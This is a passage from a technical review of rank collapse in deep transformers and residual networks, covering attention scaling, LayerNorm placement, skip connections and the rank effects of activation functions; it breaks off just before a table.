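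For example, suppose tokens start with a similarity of 0.1, so the common vector holds 10% of the squared norm. With $\alpha = 1$, twelve layers multiply the common part's squared norm by $2^{12} = 4{,}096$, and token similarity rises to 0.998. To prevent this, Noci and colleagues set $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\sqrt{L}$, which lowers the branch-to-skip ratio, the size of a block's own derivative relative to that of the skip connection around it. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{12}$, the common part's squared norm grows by a factor of only 2.6, and token similarity reaches 0.23. The growth factor is $(1+1/L)^L$, which never exceeds $e \approx 2.72$, so token similarity stays near 0.23 at any depth.

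Noci and colleagues tested the scaling on German-to-English translation, using transformers with six encoder and six decoder layers. They measured translation quality in BLEU, which scores overlap with reference translations.

| Training method | Normalisation | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | Post-Norm | 31.36 |
| Plain gradient descent, scaled blocks | None | 32.79 |
| Plain gradient descent, scaled blocks, larger attention scores | None | 35.69 |
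| Adam | Post-Norm | 35.39 |
| Adam | Pre-Norm | 35.10 |

Scaling the blocks helped, but most of the improvement came from multiplying the attention scores by a constant, which directly enlarges the query and key gradients. So the results support the $1/\sqrt{L}$ rule less strongly than they support the claim that weak query and key gradients hold training back.

### Long sequences and concentrated attention

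Noci and colleagues assume uniform attention, which makes all tokens identical after a single layer without a skip connection. In *Mind the Gap*, Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024) object that this assumes much of what needs explaining. They start from softmax attention with random weights. The rows of the attention matrix sum to one, so the matrix preserves any vector that all tokens share. For perpendicular input tokens of equal length, they prove that all but the largest singular value of the matrix shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of tokens $n$ grows. Because of this spectral gap between the largest singular value and the rest, each attention layer shrinks the differences between tokens relative to the vector they share, and the effect is stronger for longer sequences.

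They conclude that tokens converge to a single point within one layer as the sequence gets longer, which they call "rank collapse in width", where width means sequence length. But their theorem is about the stable rank of $XX^\top$, the matrix of dot products between tokens. Its singular values are the squares of those of $X$, which makes the largest one even more dominant. With perpendicular input tokens and attention scores with a standard deviation of 1, the common vector accounts for only about $1/e$, or 37%, of the output's squared norm in a long sequence. The other 63% is spread thinly over many directions, so the stable rank of $XX^\top$ approaches 1 even though the tokens are still far from identical.

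A second layer comes much closer to making the tokens identical, because they now share a common vector. Even if their average cosine similarity is only 0.1, one layer of attention over 1,000 tokens raises it to about 0.98. Nait Saada and colleagues observed a stable rank close to 1 in untrained BERT-family models on real text, and in attention blocks with skip connections, LayerNorm or both.

Their remedy subtracts $1/n$ from every attention weight, which is the same as subtracting the average value vector from the output. The stable rank then grows in proportion to sequence length. The change slows the collapse across depth but doesn't stop it, because averaging between tokens is only one of two causes of falling rank in these networks. The other is the long product of random value matrices, which stretches a few directions far more than the rest, so the rank falls with depth even when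 each token attends only to itself.

Larger query and key weights concentrate attention on fewer tokens, which makes the averaging that causes collapse less even. However, *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) shows that this leads to a different failure, entropy collapse, in which each token attends to only a few others. Random initial weights determine which ones, so the attention pattern has nothing to do with meaning, and training becomes unstable.

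Their theory covers very long sequences and finds a sharp threshold between the two failures. They write the standard deviation of the attention scores as $\beta\sqrt{\ln n}$ (this $\beta$ is unrelated to the one in Dong's theorem). For normalised tokens with average cosine similarity $\rho$, the threshold is

$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{1-\rho}}.$$

Below the threshold $\beta_c$, attention is close to uniform, and a single layer without a skip connection brings the cosine similarity to 1. Above it, the sum of a token's squared attention weights is $1-\beta_c/\beta$. At twice the threshold this sum is one half, the same as if attention were split equally between two tokens. For 1,024 perpendicular tokens, the threshold corresponds to scores with a standard deviation of about 3.7. Real sequences are finite, so the change is gradual, and Giorlandino and Goldt expect it to begin at about half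 the threshold.

Skip connections can counteract rank collapse, because they carry the differences between tokens past the averaging. But skip connections can't make concentrated attention meaningful, so Giorlandino and Goldt recommend combining small query and key weights with strong skip connections. They trained a 60-layer BERT-style model on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, from two starting points in each regime. Those that started in rank collapse or entropy collapse failed to train, as the theory predicted.

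The theory also predicts that query and key gradients vanish below the threshold, even for distinct tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt explain that training can still begin from the recommended starting point because the gradients vanish only at initialisation. The token embeddings receive gradients through the skip connections, and the first update breaks the symmetry between tokens that the calculation depends on.

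They then tested attention with the average value vector removed, the same change Nait Saada and colleagues proposed. In preliminary experiments, a 30-layer model with this change trained in settings where standard attention failed. For models with a causal mask, the theory is only an approximation. Early tokens average over too few others to collapse in this way, so the theory predicts collapse only among the later tokens of a long sequence.

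### The dispute over LayerNorm

Dong and colleagues wrote that LayerNorm "plays no role" in rank collapse. They argued that its rescaling can be absorbed into the value weights, which leaves another attention-only network. Wu and colleagues found an error in this argument. LayerNorm rescales each row of the representation matrix (one token) by a different factor, and value weights can't reproduce this because they act on the columns.

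Wu and colleagues then studied attention followed by a rescaling of each token to unit length, which is RMSNorm up to a constant. The tokens still converge exponentially to a single point if every value matrix only rotates or reflects vectors, every token can influence every other, and the input has full rank and no more tokens than dimensions. They also proved that with other value matrices, the tokens can settle into arrangements of any rank from one to full.

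The paper's smallest example has two tokens of width two under a causal mask. The first token attends only to itself, and the second attends equally to both. At each layer, the value matrix turns the attention average $(u, v)$ into $(u, wu + v)$ for some constant $w$ above 1, and the result is rescaled to unit length. With $w = 2$, the first token can settle at $(0, 1)$ and the second at $(-0.5, -0.87)$. The average of the two is $(-0.25, 0.07)$, which the value matrix turns into $(-0.25, -0.43)$, and rescaling gives $(-0.5, -0.87)$ again. Without the rescaling, the second token's own contribution would halve at every layer until only the first token's contribution remained.

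This result shows only that higher-rank arrangements can occur. Wu and colleagues chose the weights by hand, and in simulations only a fairly small set of starting points led to such arrangements. In untrained BERT variants, they found that the residual fell towards zero in attention-only networks but levelled off once they added LayerNorm. Because they measured the residual's absolute size, part of this difference may come from LayerNorm restoring the length of vectors that would otherwise have shrunk.

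Cirrincione (2026), in *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking*, argues that LayerNorm leaves the exact rank unchanged when its learned offset $\beta$ is zero. LayerNorm multiplies each token's row by a nonzero number, which cannot change the matrix's rank. Subtracting each token's mean also preserves rank, except in special cases that Cirrincione's conditions exclude. The learned scales preserve it too, as long as none of them is zero.

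Cirrincione also claims this for affine rank, which is the rank after subtracting one token from all the others, but the stated conditions don't quite guarantee it. Three distinct tokens on a line that misses the origin have affine rank one. Rescaling them to equal length moves them to three distinct points on a circle, which can't all lie on one line, so their affine rank rises to two. Such inputs are unusual, and the result for ordinary rank still holds.

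The results of Wu and of Cirrincione are compatible because Cirrincione's concerns exact rank across a single normalisation, while Wu's concerns where the tokens end up after many layers. Exact rank at each step doesn't settle what happens over many layers, since a sequence of full-rank matrices can approach a matrix of rank one. In Dong's attention-only networks, for instance, the exact rank can stay full at every finite depth while the residual goes to zero. LayerNorm can affect long-run behaviour because rescaling the tokens at one layer changes what the next layer averages. Cirrincione's broader statement that LayerNorm "neither contributes to nor mitigates" rank collapse therefore holds for exact rank at each step but not for long-run behaviour.

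LayerNorm can also change effective rank immediately. The tokens $(100, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ have an exact rank of 2, but their effective rank, computed from singular values, is only 1.06 because the first token is much longer than the second. Rescaling them to equal length raises the effective rank to 2. When tokens differ greatly in length, normalisation can therefore raise effective rank a lot without adding any new direction.

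Cirrincione argues that skip connections generically prevent exact rank from collapsing, while Noci and colleagues show that tokens can still become almost perfectly aligned. Both can be true because tokens with a similarity of 0.998 still differ slightly, so their matrix can have full rank.

### Trained networks with all their parts

Most of these theorems apply to random or hand-chosen weights, and none covers a trained transformer with all its components. In *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024) question whether collapse is inevitable, even in theory, when a network has skip connections. They analyse a network that uses the same attention matrix and weights at every layer.

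Suppose a direction in the residual stream is an eigenvector of the combined value and output matrix, with eigenvalue $h$. Each layer multiplies the common vector along that direction by $1+h$. It multiplies a pattern of differences between tokens by $1+hp$, where $p$ is the pattern's eigenvalue in the attention matrix and always has magnitude below one. With $h = 0.5$ and $p = 0.1$, the common vector grows by 50% per layer and the differences by only 5%, so the tokens become alike. With $h = -0.5$, the common vector halves while the differences shrink by only 5%, so the tokens stay distinct. The rank usually still falls to one in the limit because a single pattern dominates, but the tokens in that pattern are not identical. Dovonon and colleagues could not extend the analysis to LayerNorm or feed-forward blocks, and it gives no rate of convergence.

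The measurements on trained models are mixed. In four image transformers trained on ImageNet, tokens grew more alike with depth, although effective rank stayed fairly high in the 12-layer models. In a small image transformer trained on CIFAR-100, tokens became less alike with depth, and in a BERT-style language model, token similarity went up and down.

Dovonon and colleagues also recorded how effective rank changed across each type of component. In all seven unmodified models, it rose by between 0.6 and 19 across LayerNorm and fell by between 0.2 and 19 across attention. These figures fit the view that attention reduces effective dimensionality, and they show that LayerNorm's neutrality does not extend to effective rank. Effective rank also fell across the feed-forward blocks in six of the seven models, which is harder to explain because the theory of Dong and colleagues describes these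 blocks as counteracting collapse.

Wu and colleagues examined trained versions of BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts. The token matrices kept full exact rank through all layers, but the average absolute cosine similarity between tokens rose. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* reports a partial collapse in GPT-2 Medium and image transformers, where many tokens align almost perfectly but others remain separate. An average similarity can't distinguish this partial collapse from moderate alignment among all tokens, and theories that describe a sequence by one average correlation leave out such groups of aligned tokens.

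## How do skip connections and normalisation placement decide how much rank survives before training?

Networks lose rank even without attention. Everett studied this loss by measuring the effective rank of the input-output Jacobian, as a share of the width, in stacks of feed-forward blocks with random initial weights. The experiments used random Gaussian inputs instead of real data, and most of the networks were 256 wide, far narrower than a large language model.

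### How a skip connection restores rank

In a plain stack, without skip connections, the Jacobian is a product with one factor per block:

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_0} = J_L J_{L-1} \cdots J_1, \qquad J_\ell = W_{\text{down}}\,D\,W_{\text{up}}.$$

The diagonal matrix $D$ holds the activation function's slopes at the current input, each of which is 0 or 1 for ReLU. Multiplying across layers limits exact rank and also lowers effective rank, because small differences between directions compound. If each of 48 layers shrank one direction by 10% and left another unchanged, the first would end up 0.6% as large as the second.

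A plain stack avoids this only under dynamical isometry, meaning that all singular values of the Jacobian stay close to one. In practice this requires orthogonal weight matrices and an activation function whose slope is almost always near 1 or −1. ReLU does not meet the slope requirement because its slope is zero for half of its inputs. Nearly linear functions meet it, but a network built from them can compute little more than a linear map. The absolute value function also meets it, but Everett cites earlier work showing that it drives different inputs towards the same representation.

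A skip connection adds the identity matrix $I$ to each factor. If the network multiplies each block's output by a constant $\alpha$ before the addition, the factor becomes $I + \alpha J_\ell$. Directions that the block removes still pass through the identity unchanged.

Everett made this repair visible in a 48-block Pre-Norm network with ReLU by having each skip connection span four blocks instead of one. The effective rank fell through each group of four blocks and jumped back up at the skip. Let $A$ be the Jacobian at the start of a group and $B$ the product of the group's four block Jacobians. Just before the skip, the Jacobian is $BA$, which has lost rank. The skip then adds $A$ back, giving $A + BA = (I+B)A$. The exact rank of this matrix cannot exceed that of $A$, so a skip connection can undo the loss within its own group but not the losses before it.

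With a skip around every block, the rank declined smoothly instead of following the sawtooth pattern. It stayed high throughout with $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{48}$ and collapsed without any skips.

### The branch-to-skip ratio

How much rank a block costs depends on how large its own derivative is next to the identity. Everett defines the branch-to-skip ratio of block $\ell$ as

$$r_\ell = \frac{\lVert \alpha J_\ell \rVert_F}{\lVert I \rVert_F},$$

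where the Frobenius norm $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. A ratio near zero means that nearly all of the gradient goes around the block. A large ratio means that most of it goes through the weight matrices and the activation function, where it loses rank.

The ratio at initialisation follows from the sizes of the random weights. Let $g$ be the initial weight scale, with $g = 1$ as the standard setting, so that each weight has variance $g^2$ divided by the number of inputs to its matrix. On average, each of the two matrices multiplies the squared size of the derivative by $g^2$, and ReLU halves it by zeroing half of the slopes. For a block whose input has a root mean square of 1, the ratio is therefore

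$$r = \frac{\alpha g^2}{\sqrt{2}},$$

or about 0.71 when $\alpha = g = 1$. Halving the initial weights in both matrices has the same effect as dividing $\alpha$ by four. In fact, the two changes give exactly the same function at initialisation, because ReLU without bias terms scales its output in proportion to its input.

The placement of the normalisation determines what happens to this ratio with depth. In a Pre-Norm network, the block divides its input by the root mean square of the residual stream, which also divides the block's derivative by that amount. Each block adds a vector nearly perpendicular to the existing stream, so the squared lengths add up. With $\alpha = g = 1$ and a starting mean square of 1, each block adds about one half, and the mean square after $\ell$ blocks is $1 + \ell/2$. The stream therefore grows roughly as the square root of the layer number, and the ratio shrinks:

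$$r_\ell = \frac{1/\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{1 + (\ell-1)/2}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\ell+1}}.$$

In a Post-Norm network, the normalisation resets the residual stream to a root mean square of 1 after every addition. It also multiplies the derivatives of the block and the skip connection by the same factor, so the ratio between them never changes.

| Block | Pre-Norm ratio | Post-Norm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
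| 48 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| 384 | 0.05 | 0.71 |

The residual stream grows with depth in Pre-Norm networks, so later blocks remove less and less rank and the effective rank levels off. Post-Norm blocks keep removing rank at the same rate until almost none remains. Normalising each block's output before adding it to the stream also lets the stream grow, and Everett found that the effective rank levels off in this case too.

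Networks with no normalisation lose rank as fast as Post-Norm networks, even though their stream grows. In a ReLU network, making the stream ten times longer makes the block output ten times longer and leaves the block's derivative unchanged, so the ratio of block output to stream stays constant, as it does in Post-Norm networks. The stream also grows exponentially, by a factor of about 17,000 over 48 blocks at the standard setting, so these networks need very small block outputs or some other limit on the stream's size.

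### Why depth enters as a square root

Multiplying out the factors $I + \alpha J_\ell$ gives a sum over paths, similar to the one that Dong and colleagues used for attention heads:

$$\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_0} = I + \alpha\sum_{\ell} J_\ell + \alpha^2\sum_{\ell<m} J_m J_\ell + \cdots$$

The identity term is the path that skips every block. The next term sums the paths through exactly one block. Later terms sum longer paths, which multiply more block Jacobians and so have lower rank.

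At initialisation, the block Jacobians are nearly independent random matrices, so their sum grows like a random walk, in which $L$ steps of equal size end about $\sqrt{L}$ steps from the start. In a Post-Norm network with 384 blocks, each step is 0.71 times the size of the identity, so the one-block paths should add up to $0.71 \times \sqrt{384} \approx 13.9$ times the size of the identity. Everett measured 14. In a Pre-Norm network, the squared step sizes are $1/2, 1/3, 1/4$ and so on, which sum to about 5.5 over 384 blocks. The total should therefore be about $\sqrt{5.5} \approx 2.35$ times the size of the identity, and Everett measured 2.4. The Pre-Norm total grows without limit, but so slowly that it would reach only about 3.7 after a million blocks.

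The same reasoning applies to longer paths. Sending a path through one more block multiplies its size by a constant times $\alpha g^2$ and multiplies the number of paths by roughly $L$. The paths add as a random walk, so their sum grows with the square root of their number, and each extra block multiplies the sum by a factor proportional to $\alpha g^2\sqrt{L}$. Everett concludes that initial rank depends on the weight scale $g$, the block multiplier $\alpha$ and the depth $L$ only through this product, with a separate curve for each normalisation placement.

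To test the rule, Everett found the value of $\alpha g^2$ that held the effective rank at 40%, 50% or 60% of the width as depth varied. This value fell as a power of depth, with exponents between −0.46 and −0.57. The exponent would be −0.5 if the block contributions added up like a random walk, and −1 if they all pointed the same way. A network four times as deep needs about half the $\alpha g^2$ to keep the same rank. The $1/\sqrt{L}$ scaling that Noci and colleagues derived for attention therefore also keeps the rank of these feed-forward stacks roughly constant as depth changes.

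The random-walk argument shows which combination of settings matters but gives no formula for the rank, so Everett measured it instead. The rank starts to fall when $\alpha g^2\sqrt{L}$ reaches about 1. Beyond that point, it drops to zero with Post-Norm and levels off at a moderate value with Pre-Norm.

Everett also checked the independence assumption in the feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Medium, which use GELU and have attention blocks in between. With random weights, the block Jacobians added up exactly as the random walk predicts. After training, they were weakly aligned. Their sum was 1.8 times the prediction in the small model, where full alignment would have given 3.3 times, and 2.2 times in the medium one, where it would have given 4.6. The ratio still fell with depth, and the stream grew faster than at initialisation, mostly in the last few blocks. These measurements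 tracked the stream for only one prompt and did not include the rank of the whole model's Jacobian, so they support the assumptions behind the rule more than the rule itself.

### Does normalisation delete directions from the gradient?

Normalisation could also lower rank more directly. Making a vector longer does not change the output of RMSNorm, so the derivative of RMSNorm is zero along the vector's own direction. For a stream vector $h$ with unit direction $\hat{h}$, and learned scales of one,

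$$\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(h)}{\partial h} = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\lVert h \rVert}\,\big(I - \hat{h}\hat{h}^\top\big).$$

The fraction rescales the gradient, and the bracketed term removes one direction from it by projection. LayerNorm also removes the direction in which all entries are equal, because it subtracts the mean. In a Pre-Norm network the gradient can bypass these projections through the skip connections, but in a Post-Norm network every path passes through all of them.

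Emadi (2026), in *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability*, attributes the difficulty of training deep Post-Norm transformers to this structure and argues that gradients along some directions decay exponentially with depth. In Emadi's 36-layer language models with 774 million parameters, Post-Norm gradients were close to zero in layers 1 to 30 and spiked near the output, while Pre-Norm gradients varied smoothly. The experiment measured the size of the gradients, which can shrink without losing rank.

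Everett tested whether the projections could explain the loss of rank. The main experiment used a "detached" rescaling, which divides the stream by its root mean square, as RMSNorm does, but treats the divisor as a constant when computing derivatives. This keeps the forward pass the same and removes only the projection from the derivative. The table compares detached rescaling with other operations placed after the addition, in networks that also normalise each block's input.

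| Operation after the addition | Rescales the stream | Removes directions from every path | Effective rank with depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Pre-Norm) | No | No | Levels off |
| Mean subtraction | No | Yes | Levels off |
| Detached rescaling | Yes | No | Collapses |
| RMSNorm | Yes | Yes | Collapses |
| LayerNorm | Yes | Yes | Collapses |

Collapse occurs exactly where the operation rescales the stream. Across depths from 48 to 384 and several weight scales, replacing RMSNorm with the detached version changed the effective rank by at most 0.4% of the width, or about one direction at a width of 256.

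Repeated projections need not keep lowering the rank, because a projection can lower the exact rank only if the direction it removes lies within the space that remains. In three dimensions, projecting an object onto a plane flattens it. Projecting the result onto a second, tilted plane foreshortens it but usually leaves it two-dimensional. Everett multiplied up to 384 projections, with the removed direction drifting at random between layers, and the effective rank never fell below 98% of the width. Mean subtraction removes the same direction every time, so it removes at most one dimension in total, whatever the depth.

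Everett also cites as evidence the rapid collapse of unnormalised networks, which contain no projections. But for ReLU networks without biases, this is largely the same test as the detached rescaling, because the two Jacobians differ only by a constant factor. Together, the results rule out the projections as the main cause of rank loss in these feed-forward networks at initialisation. They do not contradict Emadi's measurements of gradient size in trained transformers with attention.

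Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, attribute small gradients to the rescaling. If a block's output has the same length as the stream and is perpendicular to it, their sum is $\sqrt{2}$ times as long, and Post-Norm divides by this factor. A gradient that travels only along the skip connections therefore shrinks by a factor of $2^{L/2}$ over $L$ blocks, or about 17 million over 48 blocks. This calculation leaves out the gradient that passes through the blocks. In Everett's ReLU networks at the standard setting, each normalisation divides the gradient by about $\sqrt{1.5}$, but the block's own derivative increases its average size by the same factor, so the gradient keeps its average size while its rank collapses. Vanishing gradients and rank collapse are thus separate problems, and Wang and colleagues also list them as distinct failures of deep Post-Norm transformers.

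### Which networks train

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, Everett trained each combination of depth and initial weight scale at a range of learning rates and kept the best accuracy. Every Pre-Norm network started with an effective rank above 20% of its width and trained successfully. Many deep Post-Norm networks failed. Accuracy fell to chance where the initial rank was 1–2% of the width, or about three to five directions out of 256. Less severe collapse lowered accuracy by several percentage points.

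The table gives the highest learning rate at which each kind of network reached 40% accuracy. Everett tried rates up to 0.01, and a dash means the network didn't reach 40% at any of them.

| Network | 12 blocks | 24 | 48 | 96 | 192 | 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-Norm, all weight scales | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Post-Norm, $g = 0.5$ | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.00003 |
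| Post-Norm, $g = 1$ | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | – | – |
| Post-Norm, $g = 2$ | 0.003 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | – | – | – |

As depth increases, the usable range of learning rates narrows well before accuracy deteriorates. With $g = 0.5$, the largest usable learning rate falls by a factor of about 300 between 12 and 384 blocks, yet the best accuracy never drops below 50%.

The table also suggests that initial rank is only part of the explanation. A Post-Norm network with $g = 0.5$ and 384 blocks has the same value of $\alpha g^2\sqrt{L}$ as one with $g = 1$ and 24 blocks, so they should start with about the same rank under Everett's rule. Both train, but the deeper one needs a learning rate about 30 times lower. Changing the depth or the weight scale alters much besides rank, so the experiment does not isolate rank as the cause of failure. The task is also too easy to show whether a moderate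 loss of rank would hurt performance on tasks where depth matters.

Everett's networks contain no attention, but *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) reports a related result for vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. Without skip connections, the effective rank of the representations in nine-layer models fell from about 40 at the first block to a minimum of 11. Two of the eight runs fell to roughly rank one and classified images no better than chance. Models with skip connections kept a much higher rank. This is evidence that skip connections matter in trained networks with attention, but it is about the rank of the representation matrix, so it does not test the predictions about the Jacobian.

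### The cost of preserving rank

The easiest way to preserve the Jacobian's rank is to make every block's output nearly zero, but then the network barely changes its input. If the outputs are small but still useful, each block reads nearly the same stream and adds its own small correction, so the network resembles an ensemble of shallow networks whose outputs are added together. Its later blocks build little on what earlier ones computed, unlike those in a network that composes its layers.

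The path expansion shows how much the network behaves like an ensemble under each placement. In a 48-block Pre-Norm network with $\alpha = 1$, Everett found that paths through three blocks contribute the most to the size of the Jacobian. With $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{48}$, the path that skips every block contributes the most. For a 48-block Post-Norm network with $\alpha = 1$, the random-walk estimate is that paths through 16 blocks contribute the most, which is why its gradient loses so much more rank. Everett therefore describes rank collapse and ensemble-like behaviour as opposite ends of a tradeoff, and suggests that the shrinking ratio may explain why deep layers contribute little in trained Pre-Norm language models.

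Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) proposed the ensemble view in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*. They trained an image network with 54 blocks, each with a skip connection, and then deleted blocks one at a time. No single deletion noticeably affected accuracy, except for the few blocks that reduce the image resolution. In a 15-layer network without skip connections, deleting any layer reduced accuracy to chance. Deleting or reordering more blocks in the 54-block network raised the error gradually, as removing members from an ensemble would. Most of the gradient came from paths through fewer than about 20 blocks, although a typical path goes through 27.

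*On residual network depth* (Dherin and Munn, 2025) formalises the idea by expanding the network's output in powers of the block multiplier. In this account, adding depth enlarges the implicit ensemble, and a smaller multiplier keeps the expansion from growing too large, which allows training without normalisation.

Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured how far each layer rotates the residual stream in the Pythia models. The first and last layers rotated it sharply, while the middle layers each made a similar small change, and consecutive changes were only weakly related. They also fitted a formula to the losses of about 200 models and found that the part due to limited depth falls as depth to the power $-1.2 \pm 0.3$. Averaging independent errors would give a power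 of −1, because the mean squared error of an average is inversely proportional to the number of estimates. The fit alone cannot establish averaging, since layers that follow a smooth path in small steps can also produce a power law, but the weak relation between consecutive changes favours averaging.

It is less clear that a small initial ratio prevents layers from learning to compose. Everett points out that neighbouring blocks could first learn to cooperate in small groups, which would need only short paths, and that a small gradient can still have a large effect on what a network learns. Everett also cites experiments in which transformers learned compositional solutions instead of memorising when their initial weights were unusually small. But many leading language models keep $\alpha = 1$, which Everett takes as a hint that stronger blocks help in practice.

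Chen and Wei's Post-Norm design, KEEL, also complicates the tradeoff. It multiplies the skip connection by the number of blocks $L$ before the normalisation, which lowers the branch-to-skip ratio to roughly $1/L$. KEEL therefore starts closer to the ensemble end than an ordinary Pre-Norm network, whose ratio falls only as $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Yet Chen and Wei found that it outperformed Pre-Norm at every depth from 64 to 1,024, with the largest gains in mathematics and code. KEEL also tolerates higher learning rates, which may account for some of its advantage. Even so, a network that starts with nearly inactive blocks can still make good use of its depth, because training changes the ratio.

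## How can an activation function both remove and add dimensions?

Everett treats activation functions as operations that reduce rank, while Nachum, Bondaschi and colleagues (2024) prove in *Batch Normalization Decomposed* that ReLU can raise it. Both are right because Everett measures the rank of the Jacobian at one input, and Nachum and colleagues study the rank of the matrix of vectors that a layer produces from many inputs.

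An activation function can remove and add dimensions at the same time, as in a two-unit network that maps a number $x$ to the pair $(x, -x)$ and then applies ReLU to each entry.

| Input $x$ | Before ReLU | After ReLU | Slope of ReLU at each unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 and 1 |
| 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | undefined at the kink |
| 1 | (1, −1) | (1, 0) | 1 and 0 |

Before ReLU, the three points lie on a line and their matrix has rank one. Afterwards, two of them point in perpendicular directions and the rank is two. The participation ratio of the centred points also rises, from 1 to 1.6. At $x = 1$, the second unit has a slope of zero. ReLU's own Jacobian there has rank one instead of two, so a small change in what the second unit receives has no effect on the output. At $x = -1$, the same is true of the first unit. ReLU removes a different direction at each of these two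 inputs, which moves the points off their line. A linear map would discard the same direction for every input and could not raise the rank of the set.

### How far one layer can raise the exact rank

ReLU can turn a line through the origin into at most two directions. *Expand More, Shrink Less* (2026) proves this for any positively homogeneous activation, meaning one where multiplying the input by any $t > 0$ also multiplies the output by $t$. All points on one side of the origin are positive multiples of a single vector, so their outputs are too. The points on the other side give the second direction.

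Other activations can add more dimensions. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) gives an example with the exponential function, which sends multiples of $(1, 2)$ to points $(u, u^2)$ on a parabola. Multiples of $(1, 2, 3)$ would become $(u, u^2, u^3)$ and span three dimensions. GELU and SiLU also bend lines into curves.

A wide enough ReLU layer can reach full exact rank when no two inputs are collinear. Nachum and colleagues prove this for random normal weights and any $N$ such inputs. Each random unit receives positive values for some inputs and negative values for the rest. If the rarest such sign pattern has probability $q$, the layer needs at most $N/q$ units on average before its outputs have rank $N$.

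For 50 perpendicular inputs, all $2^{50}$ patterns are equally likely, and this bound is about $6 \times 10^{16}$ units. Becchetti, Russo and Skorupinski (2026), in *Dimension-Free Rank Lifting from Random Hyperplane Arrangements*, replaced it with one that depends only on the number of inputs and the smallest angle $\theta$ between the lines they lie on. Until the rank is full, each new random unit raises it with probability at least $\theta/(4\pi)$, so 400 units are enough on average for the 50 perpendicular inputs.

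The argument starts with a rank that is not full, which means some fixed weighted sum of the outputs for the different inputs is zero at every existing unit. For a new ReLU unit, this sum is a piecewise linear function of the unit's weights. When a change in the weights switches the unit on or off for a single input, the linear formula changes, so the sum cannot be zero on both sides of the switch. A substantial share of random weights must therefore make the sum nonzero. The theorem covers ReLU, its powers and other positively homogeneous activations, but not GELU or SiLU.

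Full exact rank means that a linear readout could fit any labels for these inputs, though it might need huge weights because the smallest singular value can be tiny. Becchetti and colleagues also give a width for ReLU that guarantees the smallest singular value stays away from zero. Ignoring logarithmic factors, halving the smallest angle between inputs multiplies this width by eight, but only doubles the width needed for full exact rank.

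### The rank-gain theorem

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* bounds the gain in participation ratio rather than in exact rank. The theorem concerns the matrix $C$ of correlations between a layer's $D$ units, computed over many inputs. It assumes that the values entering the activation are jointly normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the activation is nonlinear, with its outputs shifted and rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1.

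The participation ratio of a correlation matrix is $D^2/\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2$. The diagonal entries are always 1, so the ratio rises whenever correlations between different units weaken. If two units have correlation $r$ before the activation, their correlation afterwards is

$$K(r) = a\,r + w_2 r^2 + w_3 r^3 + \cdots,$$

where the coefficients are never negative and sum to one. Higher powers of a number between −1 and 1 are smaller in size, so the activation cannot strengthen a correlation. The coefficient $a$ is the share of the output's variance that a straight line accounts for, and a lower $a$ means a more strongly nonlinear function. The theorem states that

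$$\frac{\mathrm{PR}(K(C))}{\mathrm{PR}(C)} \;\ge\; 1 + \frac{1-a}{1+a}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i \ne j} C_{ij}^2\,(1 - C_{ij}^2)}{\sum_{i,j} C_{ij}^2}.$$

The participation ratio therefore rises unless every correlation is already 0, 1 or −1.

For ReLU, the linear share $a$ is about 0.73, and a correlation of 0.5 becomes 0.43. If 100 units all have correlation 0.5 with one another, the participation ratio rises from 3.9 to 5.3, a gain of 36%, of which the theorem guarantees 11%. GELU's linear share is almost the same, 0.72, so this mechanism gives little reason to expect the two functions to differ.

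The same formula shows why the gain across the set of inputs and the loss at each input go together. Subtracting 1 from each value a ReLU unit receives lowers $a$ to 0.37 and triples the factor $(1-a)/(1+a)$, from 0.15 to 0.46, but it also raises the share of inputs where the unit's slope is zero from 50% to 84%. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* finds this tradeoff for most activations, and argues that pressure towards diverse features can push units into a state where they no longer learn.

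The gain depends on the assumption of equal variances, which gives every unit the same weight. *Expand More, Shrink Less*, which studies recommendation models, proves that effective rank can also fall across a feed-forward map with random weights when the activation weakens low-variance directions more than the main ones. The theorem assumes this condition, so it doesn't show how often rank falls this way.

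### Why centring must follow the activation

If each layer weakens the correlations between different inputs, many layers would make those inputs nearly perpendicular. *On the impact of activation and normalization in obtaining isometric embeddings* (Joudaki, Daneshmand and Bach, 2023) proves that this happens in very wide random networks without skip connections. Each layer in these networks applies a random weight matrix and the activation, subtracts the mean of the resulting vector's entries, and rescales the vector to a fixed length.

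They measure the result with isometry, computed from the matrix $G$ of dot products between $n$ inputs' vectors:

$$\mathcal{I}(G) = \frac{\det(G)^{1/n}}{\tfrac{1}{n}\,\mathrm{tr}(G)}.$$

The isometry of a set of vectors is 1 when they are perpendicular and equally long, and 0 when they are linearly dependent. Two vectors of equal length at an angle of 30° have an isometry of 0.5. Rescaling vectors to equal length never lowers isometry, whether the weights are random or trained. The activation accounts for the rest of the increase in isometry, which approaches 1 exponentially with depth.

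Subtracting the mean after the activation is essential. The table tracks two inputs with an initial cosine similarity of 0.5 through a very wide random ReLU network.

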